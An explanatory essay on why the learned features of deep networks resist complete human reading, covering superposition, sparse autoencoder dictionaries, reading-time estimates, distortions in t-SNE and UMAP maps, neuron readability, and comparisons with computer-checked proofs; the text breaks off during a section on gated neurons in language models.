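# Reading what deep networks have learned: why their features resist human survey, and what that means for science

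## Learned features and what surveying them would require

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which a training procedure sets by making repeated small corrections on examples. Scientists use such networks to predict the shapes of proteins, the weather and the properties of new materials, often without any explicit theory of the subject. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the best-known case, AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Its public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. A network that predicts this well has presumably learned something about proteins that people would like to know, and the obvious way to find out what it has learned is to examine the inside of the network.

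### What is inside a network

Suppose a biologist has a trained protein language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using one letter for each of the twenty standard kinds. During training, a program hides some of the letters in a known protein, and the network assigns a probability to each of the twenty possible letters at every hidden position. Over millions of proteins, it gets good at predicting the hidden letters.

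The computation passes through a stack of layers. At each position in the chain a layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, and some layers also mix in numbers from other positions. The basic unit is the neuron, which does very little. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ might be the rule "replace anything negative with zero". The output h is the neuron's activation. With inputs 0.5, 2 and 1, weights 2, 0.5 and −1, and b equal to zero, the sum is 1 and so is the activation. If the last input rises to 3, the sum drops to −1 and the activation is zero. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every protein. A layer's activations together form a vector, a point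 in a space with one dimension per neuron.

Training sets the weights. A formula called the loss measures how badly the network filled the gaps, and its gradient gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The procedure then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η is the step size. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

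The loss measures only how well the network guesses hidden letters, but some knowledge of biology improves the guesses. One common structure, the zinc finger, typically has two cysteines a few positions apart and two histidines further along, which together bind a zinc ion. A network that detects this pattern will guess better when one of those four letters is hidden, so training tends to strengthen whatever weights detect it. The result is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. Multiplying each activation by the matching component of the direction and adding the results gives a measure of how strongly the feature is present. In the easiest case the direction lines up with a single neuron, but it need not. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons. In either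 case, no engineer specified the zinc-finger feature, chose its location or labeled it.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network, which is more than most sciences can record about what they study. They conclude that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) keeps the word "opacity" but describes much the same situation, in which a network's mathematics is fully transparent but its meaning is largely unintelligible, because the algorithm took shape during training without anybody designing it. A biologist can print out all the numbers but can't tell from them whether any of them represent a zinc finger.

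### Three things the biologist may want

How much of the network the biologist has to read depends a great deal on why.

Suppose the model rates a patient's mutation as harmful, and the biologist only wants to know whether its ratings are reliable. Most of this can be tested without looking inside the network, by comparing ratings with laboratory measurements of mutations that were not in the training data. Reading the network helps when the biologist suspects a specific problem. For example, if the ratings seem to depend on which group of organisms a sequence comes from, it is worth finding the features responsible, and there may be only a handful. But a partial reading, however successful, cannot guarantee that the model relies on no misleading shortcut, because that claim is about every unit in the model.

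A biologist looking for new hypotheses can work with much less. If one feature is active on a stretch of sequence that no database annotates, in forty proteins with nothing else obviously in common, that is a reason to run an experiment. The reading of the features can be incomplete and even partly wrong, since the experiment provides the justification. A wrong label wastes an experiment, and when features go unread, biologists miss discoveries without knowing it.

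Learning a mechanism of nature from a network is the most demanding case. The biologist needs to know the feature, the earlier features that feed it, and its effect on the prediction. Even a complete account of how the model predicts "cysteine" describes the model, not necessarily nature. The model may rely on evolutionary statistics, because related proteins have a cysteine in the same place, and contain nothing that corresponds to a metal ion holding a fold together. Philosophers disagree about what more it takes for a model to yield understanding of the world. In any case, the biologist must first read the network, and learning a mechanism requires reading a connected part of it rather than scattered features.

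### What counts as a survey

The most ambitious response would be to read everything. A survey, in this sense, covers every unit and its connections, so that a person could afterwards vouch for the whole. It has to pass three tests:

1. *Understanding.* A person can tell what each unit responds to, and put it in words that also hold for proteins the person has not looked at.
2. *Time.* A person or a team can get to the end of the list.
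3. *Connections.* A person can follow how the units act on one another, all the way to the output.

A system can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A network of thirty neurons is short enough to read in full, but the reader may not understand any of them. A complete catalogue of well-labelled features that left out their interactions would help researchers find hypotheses but do little to explain the mechanism.

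The word "survey" comes from an argument about mathematics. In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) repeats the widely accepted view that proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalisable. For most of history, proofs had all three characteristics. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, by which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. According to Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Appel and Haken reduced the theorem to a check on 1,834 finite graphs (networks of points and lines), which took a computer more than a month. No mathematician can go through that check step by step.

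The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what kind of knowledge mathematics offers. Since nobody can survey the proof, anyone who believes the theorem relies on an additional premise, that carefully written programs reliably output truths. Because that premise is about equipment, only experience with computers can establish it, not pure reasoning. So Tymoczko accepted that people know the theorem, but held that they know it empirically, like the result of an experiment. A long dispute followed over whether running the program was a proof or an experiment. Secco and Pereira (2017) revisit that dispute with the help of Wittgenstein.

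Tyler Burge's reply, which Duede and Davey endorse, compares relying on a computer to relying on memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof remembers proving a lemma that morning, and may rely on that reasoning until there is cause for doubt. Nobody thinks the theorem then rests on an empirical study of the mathematician's memory. Burge thinks Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it does what they would have done by hand, only faster. At any moment they could say in principle which graph the program was working on and what it was doing with it.

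Of the three tests, the four-colour check fails only the one on time. Every step is intelligible and the steps connect in a known way, but there are too many of them. Burge's reply works for that reason, and for the same reason it does not carry over to a trained network. Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who trains a network on graphs already sorted into four-colourable and not. The network makes no mistakes on new test graphs, and after a minute it classifies all 1,834 graphs as four-colourable. Nobody can say how it classified any of them. Duede and Davey compare this with Burge's example of a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good track record gives people an inductive reason to believe the genius, but Duede and Davey think this does not amount to mathematical knowledge.

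That is a serious loss for mathematicians. It might matter less to a biologist, because biology relies on inductive reasons, and a model with a good track record is already a respectable instrument. But a track record only supports trusting the model on similar cases. If the biologist asks about an artificial protein unlike any that evolved, the model's past successes are little evidence that its answer is right, and knowing how it reaches its answers would start to matter.

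### Opaque to whom, and for what

Most later work on epistemic opacity starts from the definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Humphreys was writing about simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

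Whether a model is opaque depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys notes that one mathematician may count a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention, and that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and output. The same protein model can therefore be opaque to a biologist who wants a mechanism and transparent enough for one who wants a rating. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust unqualified statements that networks are or are not black boxes.

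Humphreys also borrows an observation from the physicist Steven Weinberg that fits networks better than it fits most simulations. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of tape with nothing on it marked "turbulence" or "temperature". Physicists already had those concepts and knew what to look for. A biologist studying a protein model has some of the concepts, such as zinc fingers, but must also allow for features that match no textbook concept. Humphreys later called the problem in deep networks "representational opacity", which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes as nobody being able to tell how the model represents the phenomenon of interest. In an ordinary scientific model, by contrast, somebody decided what each variable stands for.

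Not everyone attributes opacity to human limits. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* argues that simulations become opaque because their developers neglect good software engineering, and that better practice would fix this. That may well be true of a climate code that generations of students have patched, and better practice would also help with the program that trains a network. It would do little for the trained weights, because no developer wrote them and so nobody could have documented the zinc-finger feature along the way. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, including some in machine learning, does not come from the limitations of the people looking at all, in which case a cleverer or more patient reader would not be enough.

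### A proof too long to read

Sometimes nobody needs to do the survey. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. No human had read it through, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

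The certificate rests on four findings. First, the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis; experts had vetted it earlier as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Second, the code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed. Third, two independent tools found that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Fourth, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One of them checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

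Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the shorter version through six checkers, and all six accepted it.

So a proof can fail the time test badly and still leave no reasonable doubt about the theorem. Duede and Davey had argued in 2024 that checking the output with a transparent checker would solve this problem, however opaque the machine that finds the proof is.

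The checker does not make anyone understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft written with the help of several AI models, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Alpöge grants that a full write-up would for now be huge and unreadable, but expects large simplifications. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof ought to be something mathematicians can grasp and pass on, and that the AI proofs so far are not. "Empty" is too strong for a result that settles the most famous question in number theory, but there is a real difference between knowing that an answer is right and knowing why, which for now still depends on human readers. The biologist faces the same difference.

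Even with the certificate, people still had to read the theorem's statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how this can go wrong with a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting a, b and c to zero refutes it. A checker would not flag the statement, because it is well formed, but it is not Fermat's Last Theorem. For the classification of finite simple groups, another theorem that an AI system has proved in Lean, the definitions behind the statement run to about 5,600 lines, and the blogger had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Having people read the statement while the machine reads the proof works as long as the statement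 is short and its terms are familiar.

The biologist has to supply the label for a learned feature, and a label such as "zinc finger" can mean three things. It can mean that the unit is active on zinc fingers and little else, which the biologist can check against a database of annotated proteins. It can mean that the model uses the unit to fill gaps in protein sequences, which the biologist can test by changing the activation and seeing whether the predictions change. Or it can mean that the protein binds zinc where the unit is active, which has to be tested in the laboratory.

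These tests are the closest equivalent to a proof checker for features, but they are considerably weaker than Lean. Each measures how well a label fits a sample, so a label that holds for ten thousand proteins can still fail on the next one, whereas Lean checks every step of a proof. Failures are also harder to interpret. If the unit is active on a protein that the database does not list as a zinc finger, the label may be wrong, or the database may be incomplete and the biologist may have found an unlisted zinc finger.

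The shortening of the Riemann proof has no good counterpart for neural networks either. Sernau and colleagues could delete most of the original proof because the checkers would show whether what remained still proved the same theorems. Researchers use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to replace a network's activations with something more readable, but the replacement only approximates them, and no program can certify that what it leaves out does not matter.

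## How much there is to read: counts, reading time and flat maps

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers call the list a dictionary and each entry a latent, and they treat each latent as a candidate feature of the network. Suppose the biologist reads a whole dictionary, spending one minute on each latent. That is enough time to skim some of the inputs on which the latent is most active and write down a label, but not to test the label. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the biologist would get through 120,000 latents.

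Dictionaries vary widely in size. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses one with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with about 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Reading neurons instead is not obviously quicker. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about 286,000 neurons to process one token (a word or part of one) with little loss of accuracy.

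| What there is to read | Items | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on one token, Claude 3 Sonnet | under 300 | under 5 hours |
| Dictionary for Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | 273 hours |
| Neurons needed for one token, largest Gemma 3 | 286,000 | 2.4 years |
| Largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 283 years |

A team of 283 people could read all 34 million latents in a year, and AI models can already write the labels. But those latents describe a single place in the network, halfway through its layers. *Llama Scope* (2024) offers 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. Half of them have 32,768 latents each and the other half 131,072. That adds up to about 21 million latents, which would take one person about 175 years to read.

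The connections between latents would take far longer to read than the latents themselves. A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, which would take one reader 1,100 years. The 34 million latents form about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs, which would take one reader 4.8 billion years, slightly more than the age of the Earth. Everyone alive, reading full time, would need about seven months. The latents in most pairs presumably have nothing to do with each other, so reading every pair would be pointless. But something other than a human reader would have to decide which pairs to skip, and the survey would be only as good as that decision. Even for a single token, 300 active latents form 44,850 pairs, which would take one reader 19 weeks of full-time work.

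### Why the counts run high

Researchers choose how many entries a dictionary will have before training it, so 34 million is not a count of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Enlarging a dictionary changes the kind of latents it contains as well as their number, because training rewards the autoencoder for using few latents at a time. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a dictionary of five latents: circle, square, red, blue and green. Describing a red circle takes two of them. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each combination of shape and colour, so describing a red circle takes only one. The paper points out that a dictionary with tens of millions of latents has far more entries than the language has words, so there is no pressure for it to use a small set of basic meanings.

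*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a theorem about this trade-off. Suppose a network's features occur in every combination of up to K at a time, and some dictionary describes every input exactly, using at most K entries for each. Under fairly mild conditions, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must use at least 2K entries for some input. The shapes and colours show the same doubling, since going from six entries to five lengthens the description from one entry to two. If real networks behaved like this, a dictionary would have a natural size, below which descriptions suddenly got much longer. However, real dictionaries only approximate the activations, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

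Templeton and colleagues could see what happens in practice because they trained three dictionaries of different lengths on the same layer:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% |

Latents that never fired are called "dead". Excluding them leaves about 12 million latents in the largest dictionary, which would take a century to read. Some dead latents may be failures of training, and better methods have since reduced their number. Others may respond to something rare. A latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens would probably not fire in a sample of 10 million.

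Part of the growth came from latents splitting. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. A reader who moves from the smallest dictionary to the largest therefore spends ten extra minutes on San Francisco and may learn little new about the model. But the larger dictionaries also had latents with no counterpart in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes.

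How often a concept occurs in the text strongly affects whether a dictionary includes it. Templeton and colleagues took lists of 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked which items had their own latent. Common elements nearly always had one, while obscure elements did not. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents to have an even chance of inclusion.

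The longest dictionary was still incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. The other boroughs may still have been represented in the activations through combinations of latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City without a latent for the city itself. But a concept without its own latent is harder to find, because it is spread over latents with other labels.

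Templeton and colleagues declined to estimate how many features a complete dictionary would contain, but thought it quite likely that theirs was short by orders of magnitude, and that finding all the features in all the layers would take more computation than training the model had. The largest estimate comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Reading a billion labels would take 8,300 years. Amodei's figure is an informed guess, since the essay gives no calculation, but his company had studied the question more than most.

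More recent public releases have not tried to reach such numbers with a single dictionary. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools covering all sizes of Gemma 3. As far as the company knew, this was the largest open release of its kind by an AI lab. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that users tracing connections may prefer the versions with about 16,000 latents to those with 262,000, because the amount of computation can grow very large.

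### How many directions fit

A layer with a few thousand neurons could hold a billion features if their directions may overlap a little. If every direction had to be exactly perpendicular to all the others, a space with d dimensions would have room for only d features. The overlap of two directions is the dot product of their unit vectors, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. According to *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025), keeping overlaps between −0.1 and 0.1 means keeping all angles between about 84 and 96 degrees.

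A short argument shows how many such directions there must be room for. Pick N directions at random in d dimensions.

1. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The chance that their overlap exceeds ε, in either direction, is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2).
2. The N directions form about N²/2 pairs. Multiplying gives the expected number of pairs that overlap too much, which is at most N²·exp(−dε²/2).
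3. If that expected number is below 1, then at least one possible draw contains no bad pair at all, so a set of N suitable directions exists. Solving for N gives

N ≈ exp(dε²/4)

Many language models, including Llama 2 7B, have layers with d = 4,096. At ε = 0.1 the exponent is 10.24 and the formula gives about 28,000 directions. At ε = 0.2 it gives about 6 × 10¹⁷, so doubling the permitted overlap multiplies the number of directions by about 22 trillion. A billion directions would fit with overlaps below about 0.14.

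The formula gives a lower bound on the number of directions that fit, and in smaller spaces this bound is almost useless. With 768 dimensions, as in the small version of GPT-2, and ε = 0.1, it gives only six directions, although 768 exactly perpendicular ones exist.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that training also finds much denser arrangements than chance does. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each with its own vector. At an overlap of 0.0645, a formula for random directions allows only 277 vectors, even with a constant tightened by simulation. But token vectors are an awkward test case, because the vectors of related words don't need to be perpendicular. Luisto measured token vectors in thirteen smaller models and found that they often overlap substantially, by an average of 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT.

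A more serious complication is that several features are usually active at once. When a later layer (or a researcher) measures one feature by taking a dot product with its direction, every other active feature adds an error proportional to its overlap with that direction. Suppose the total error must stay below 0.2. If only one other feature is active, overlaps can be as large as 0.2, and the guaranteed number of directions is 6 × 10¹⁷. With two others active, each overlap has to stay below 0.1, and the guaranteed number falls to 28,000, while with four others active it falls to 13.

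*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most k of m features are active at once, k² log m neurons are enough, up to a constant factor, to read every feature by a dot product, and nearly that many are necessary. More elaborate ways of decoding need only about k log(m/k) neurons. The number of neurons needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer can hold exponentially many, but it grows much faster with the number active at once. These results are for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. In practice, overlaps between features have both signs and partly cancel, which presumably helps when some 300 latents are active on a token.

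All of this measures how many directions a layer could hold. A layer that could hold 6 × 10¹⁷ might use ten thousand. The geometry makes Amodei's figure of a billion possible, but it is not evidence that the figure is right.

### What a flat map loses

People are good at spotting patterns in pictures, so an obvious way to save reading time is to draw every latent as a dot on a map, with similar latents close together.

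A plane has very little room for points that are all about equally far apart. Three points can be equally far apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but a fourth has to leave the plane, forming a pyramid. The tips of nearly perpendicular unit vectors are almost equally far apart. If all overlaps are between −0.1 and 0.1, the distances between the tips are all between 1.34 and 1.48, so the largest is only about 10% greater than the smallest. If 28,000 such points are drawn on a sheet of paper, the two farthest apart will be at least 170 times as far from each other as the two closest, however they are arranged, because keeping points a minimum distance apart takes up area. A reader would see some latents close together and others far apart, even though the distances between them in the network are nearly equal.

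The popular mapping methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbouring points together rather than preserve all distances. They first find each point's nearest neighbours in the full space. Then they move the dots around the plane, pulling neighbours together and pushing other dots apart, until the neighbourhoods match as well as possible. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) classes both as methods for preserving neighbours, unlike older ones such as multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve distances. As a result, the sizes of clusters on the map and the gaps between them are unreliable. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists known artefacts, including exaggerated differences between clusters, lost variation in density and paths that do not exist, and presents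 software for showing where a map is distorted.

Most of the evidence about these maps comes from biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells and then plot the cells in two dimensions. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map. On average the two lists were at least 70% dissimilar, where a score of 70% corresponds to sharing about 14 of the 30 entries. Some neighbours were lost before the data was reduced to two dimensions, because biologists usually compress it to about 50 dimensions first.

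The maps also distorted larger-scale relations. When Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings on the map correlated at most 0.4 with those in the full data. They also picked out groups of three to eight cells that were all equally far from one another. Some groups were tight and others widely spread, but they looked the same on the map. In another test, two methods for merging datasets had mixed the cells about equally well, but UMAP pictures made one look like a success and the other like a failure. They calculated that keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take 1,842 dimensions for the worst possible data. Real cells might need fewer, but two are very unlikely to be enough.

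"The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" is best known for a network trained to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. By two measures, the resulting map preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that comparison and objected that both of its measures concern distances. They instead measured how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map belong to the same cell type. The figure was always over 90% with t-SNE and UMAP, and under 62% with the elephant. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, fewer than 40% of a cell's neighbours were also its neighbours in the full data, but most were the right type of cell. The test could have been circular, because the cell types came from clustering the data, so they repeated it on simulated cells whose true types they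 knew and got the same result.

The reply seems right about the elephant, which mixes cell types that t-SNE and UMAP keep apart. Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and shouldn't be used for measurement. They still disagree about exploration, which Chari and Pachter think the maps harm. de Bodt and colleagues, who include a co-author of the reply, compare the maps to microscopes and telescopes, and report that one of their own maps showed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. In practice, biologists largely use the maps, and *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes the workflow that ends in a UMAP plot as the de facto standard.

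These tests all used cells, and a map of latents could be less accurate. Cells come in types, so each cell has many similar cells for the map to place nearby. A latent that is nearly perpendicular to all the others has no close neighbors, so its position on the map would be close to arbitrary. Latents that split from a common ancestor do have close neighbors, and a cluster of them on the map can be a useful hint, which one can check by computing their overlaps in the full space.

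### Atlases and browsers

An activation atlas groups a network's activations so that readers don't have to look at millions of separate items. Researchers at Google and OpenAI introduced the format in 2019 for networks that classify images. They recorded a layer's activations on a million images, laid these activations out in two dimensions and averaged those in each square of a grid. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce similar activations. The pictures form a single sheet where regions of fur, for instance, shade into regions of faces. Readers choose how many squares to look at, so an atlas need not take long to read. But averaging hides whatever is rare within a square, and the layout has the same distortions as any other flat map.

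A feature browser lets users look up individual latents, as in a reference book, instead of showing an overview. On the public website Neuronpedia, a user can pick a model and a layer, search the labels, jump to a latent by its number, or enter a text and see which latents are active on it. The page for latent 1554 in a 12,288-entry dictionary for GPT-2 gives it the label "locations in London", written by an AI model. The page also lists the most similar latents, using overlaps in the full space, which avoids the distortion of a flat map. Templeton and colleagues explored their dictionaries in much the same way. They found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out, and latents for tourist attractions in other countries further still.

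With a browser for a protein model, the biologist could enter one protein and read every latent active on it, perhaps in an afternoon. Searching by label is less helpful for discovery, because a feature that matches no textbook concept has no obvious search term. The amount of data behind the browser also limits what a reader can find. The page for latent 1554 uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, about 3 million tokens in all, and many rare concepts would never appear in them.

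Neuronpedia also has a button that opens a random latent. Reading 400 random latents takes less than seven hours and is enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share of a dictionary a person can make sense of. The sample doesn't need to be any larger for 34 million latents than for 16,384. But it can't rule out rare latents. If one latent among 34 million corresponds to a misleading shortcut, a sample of 400 has about one chance in 85,000 of including it.

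## Reading the network's own neurons

The biologist first has to decide what counts as one item, and the neuron is the obvious candidate. Every network has a definite list of neurons and computes with them directly, so reading them requires no second network and introduces no approximation. Early researchers read neurons and often found ones that matched recognisable concepts. Much of the field had given up on neurons by 2023, but several groups returned to them in 2026.

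### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous neuron in the field is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and InceptionV1 seemed to be full of them. Almost no neuron in its last layer was easy to interpret, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

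Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project to explain neurons automatically. About 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

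The leading explanation was superposition, in which features outnumber neurons, so their directions have to overlap. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, and the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways a neuron can come to respond to several things. For example, suppose two neurons store two features, the first as equal activations on both neurons and the second as equal but opposite activations. Each neuron responds to both features because the features don't line up with individual neurons. The two directions are still perpendicular, so a later layer can recover both features exactly.

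Superposition proper needs more features than neurons, and the smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons. Draw the two activations as a point in a plane, and give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the other two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

The overlap between any two of these directions is −½. When several features are present, their directions add up. The next layer measures each feature by taking a dot product with its direction and then replaces negative results with zero.

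| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Dot products with A, B, C | After cutting off negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single feature comes back exactly, because the cut-off removes the interference. Two features come back at half strength, and three cancel out, so the layer appears to contain none.

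The triangle's advantage depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and add up the squared errors of the three outputs. A layer that gives A and B a neuron each and ignores C makes an error of 1 whenever C is present, which averages p. The triangle makes an error of ½ when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the triangle's average error is about 66 times smaller. If each is present more than about 46% of the time, ignoring C gives a smaller error. So when a network has limited space, overlapping its rare features and keeping its common ones apart can reduce its error.

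The features in this layer are hard to read one neuron at a time. The first neuron has an activation of 1 for A and −½ for either B or C, so nobody could tell B from C by looking at it alone. The triangle also works equally well after a rotation by any angle, and each rotation gives the neurons a different mixture of features. Knowing which features share a neuron would therefore help us learn almost nothing about how the network relates them. If real networks worked this way, researchers would have to undo the overlaps before they could read anything, which is why they built sparse autoencoders.

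### The cat and the car again

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make the case for superposition. On 15 October 2026, he published a long essay taking back much of that case. His working hypothesis is that networks were readable all along and that researchers had misread the classic examples.

To see what a neuron detects, researchers often start from a random image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the neuron's activation. The result can mislead because InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the adjusted images tend to pick up whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron's activation depends on them. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay in the Chinese technology press, Cammarata changed the method by keeping the adjusted images close to how real photographs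 activate the neuron, and by also looking for what lowers the neuron's activation most.

With these changes, neuron 4e:55 turned out to respond to V shapes. Pointed fox faces activate it, and so do jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat. Balls, wheels and round faces lower its activation. This is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it covers things that are neither, and flames are unlikely to have appeared by chance.

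The other classic example was a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads that combination. He interprets the supposed dog neurons as detecting objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, including many dogs and cars. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require.

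Some neurons respond to inputs that really do look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends to inputs related to those it already detects, and then to inputs related to the new ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an example that Leiphone repeats, a neuron for rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, to round things, to a dog in a field of flowers, and eventually to broccoli.

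A chain of reasonable steps can connect almost any two things, so somebody who sees only the finished neuron could invent a path from rapeseed to broccoli, or from rapeseed to tax law. Evidence for this idea therefore has to come from the order in which the neuron started responding to its inputs. If Cammarata is right, each new input should resemble something the neuron already detected at that point in training, whereas under superposition it need not. Cammarata followed the least readable neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1 and saw that they began responding to related inputs. A stricter test would mix the real orders with shuffled ones and check whether a judge could pick out the real ones.

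His experiments on the architecture are stronger evidence. When he retrained InceptionV1 in its original design, the deep layers came out messy again. He then kept the model's size and training data the same but added improvements that designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the improved version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mess, the improved version should have been messy too, because it had no more neurons than the original.

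He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for all kinds of car, where a larger network had many. In a more extreme test, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still readable. One covered curves and rings, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

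The squeezed layer is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because it comes early in the network, where the features are simple shapes that appear in most photographs. The triangle helps only when features are rare, so superposition would not predict much overlap in that layer. One would expect more overlap in language models, which have to store huge numbers of rare facts.

### Neuron poles and the audit of a language model

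The neurons of most recent language models differ slightly from the kind that takes one weighted sum and cuts off negative values. They compute two weighted sums of the same inputs, a gate g and a second sum u, and multiply them after passing the gate through a smooth version of the cut-off:

h = s(g) · u, where s(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

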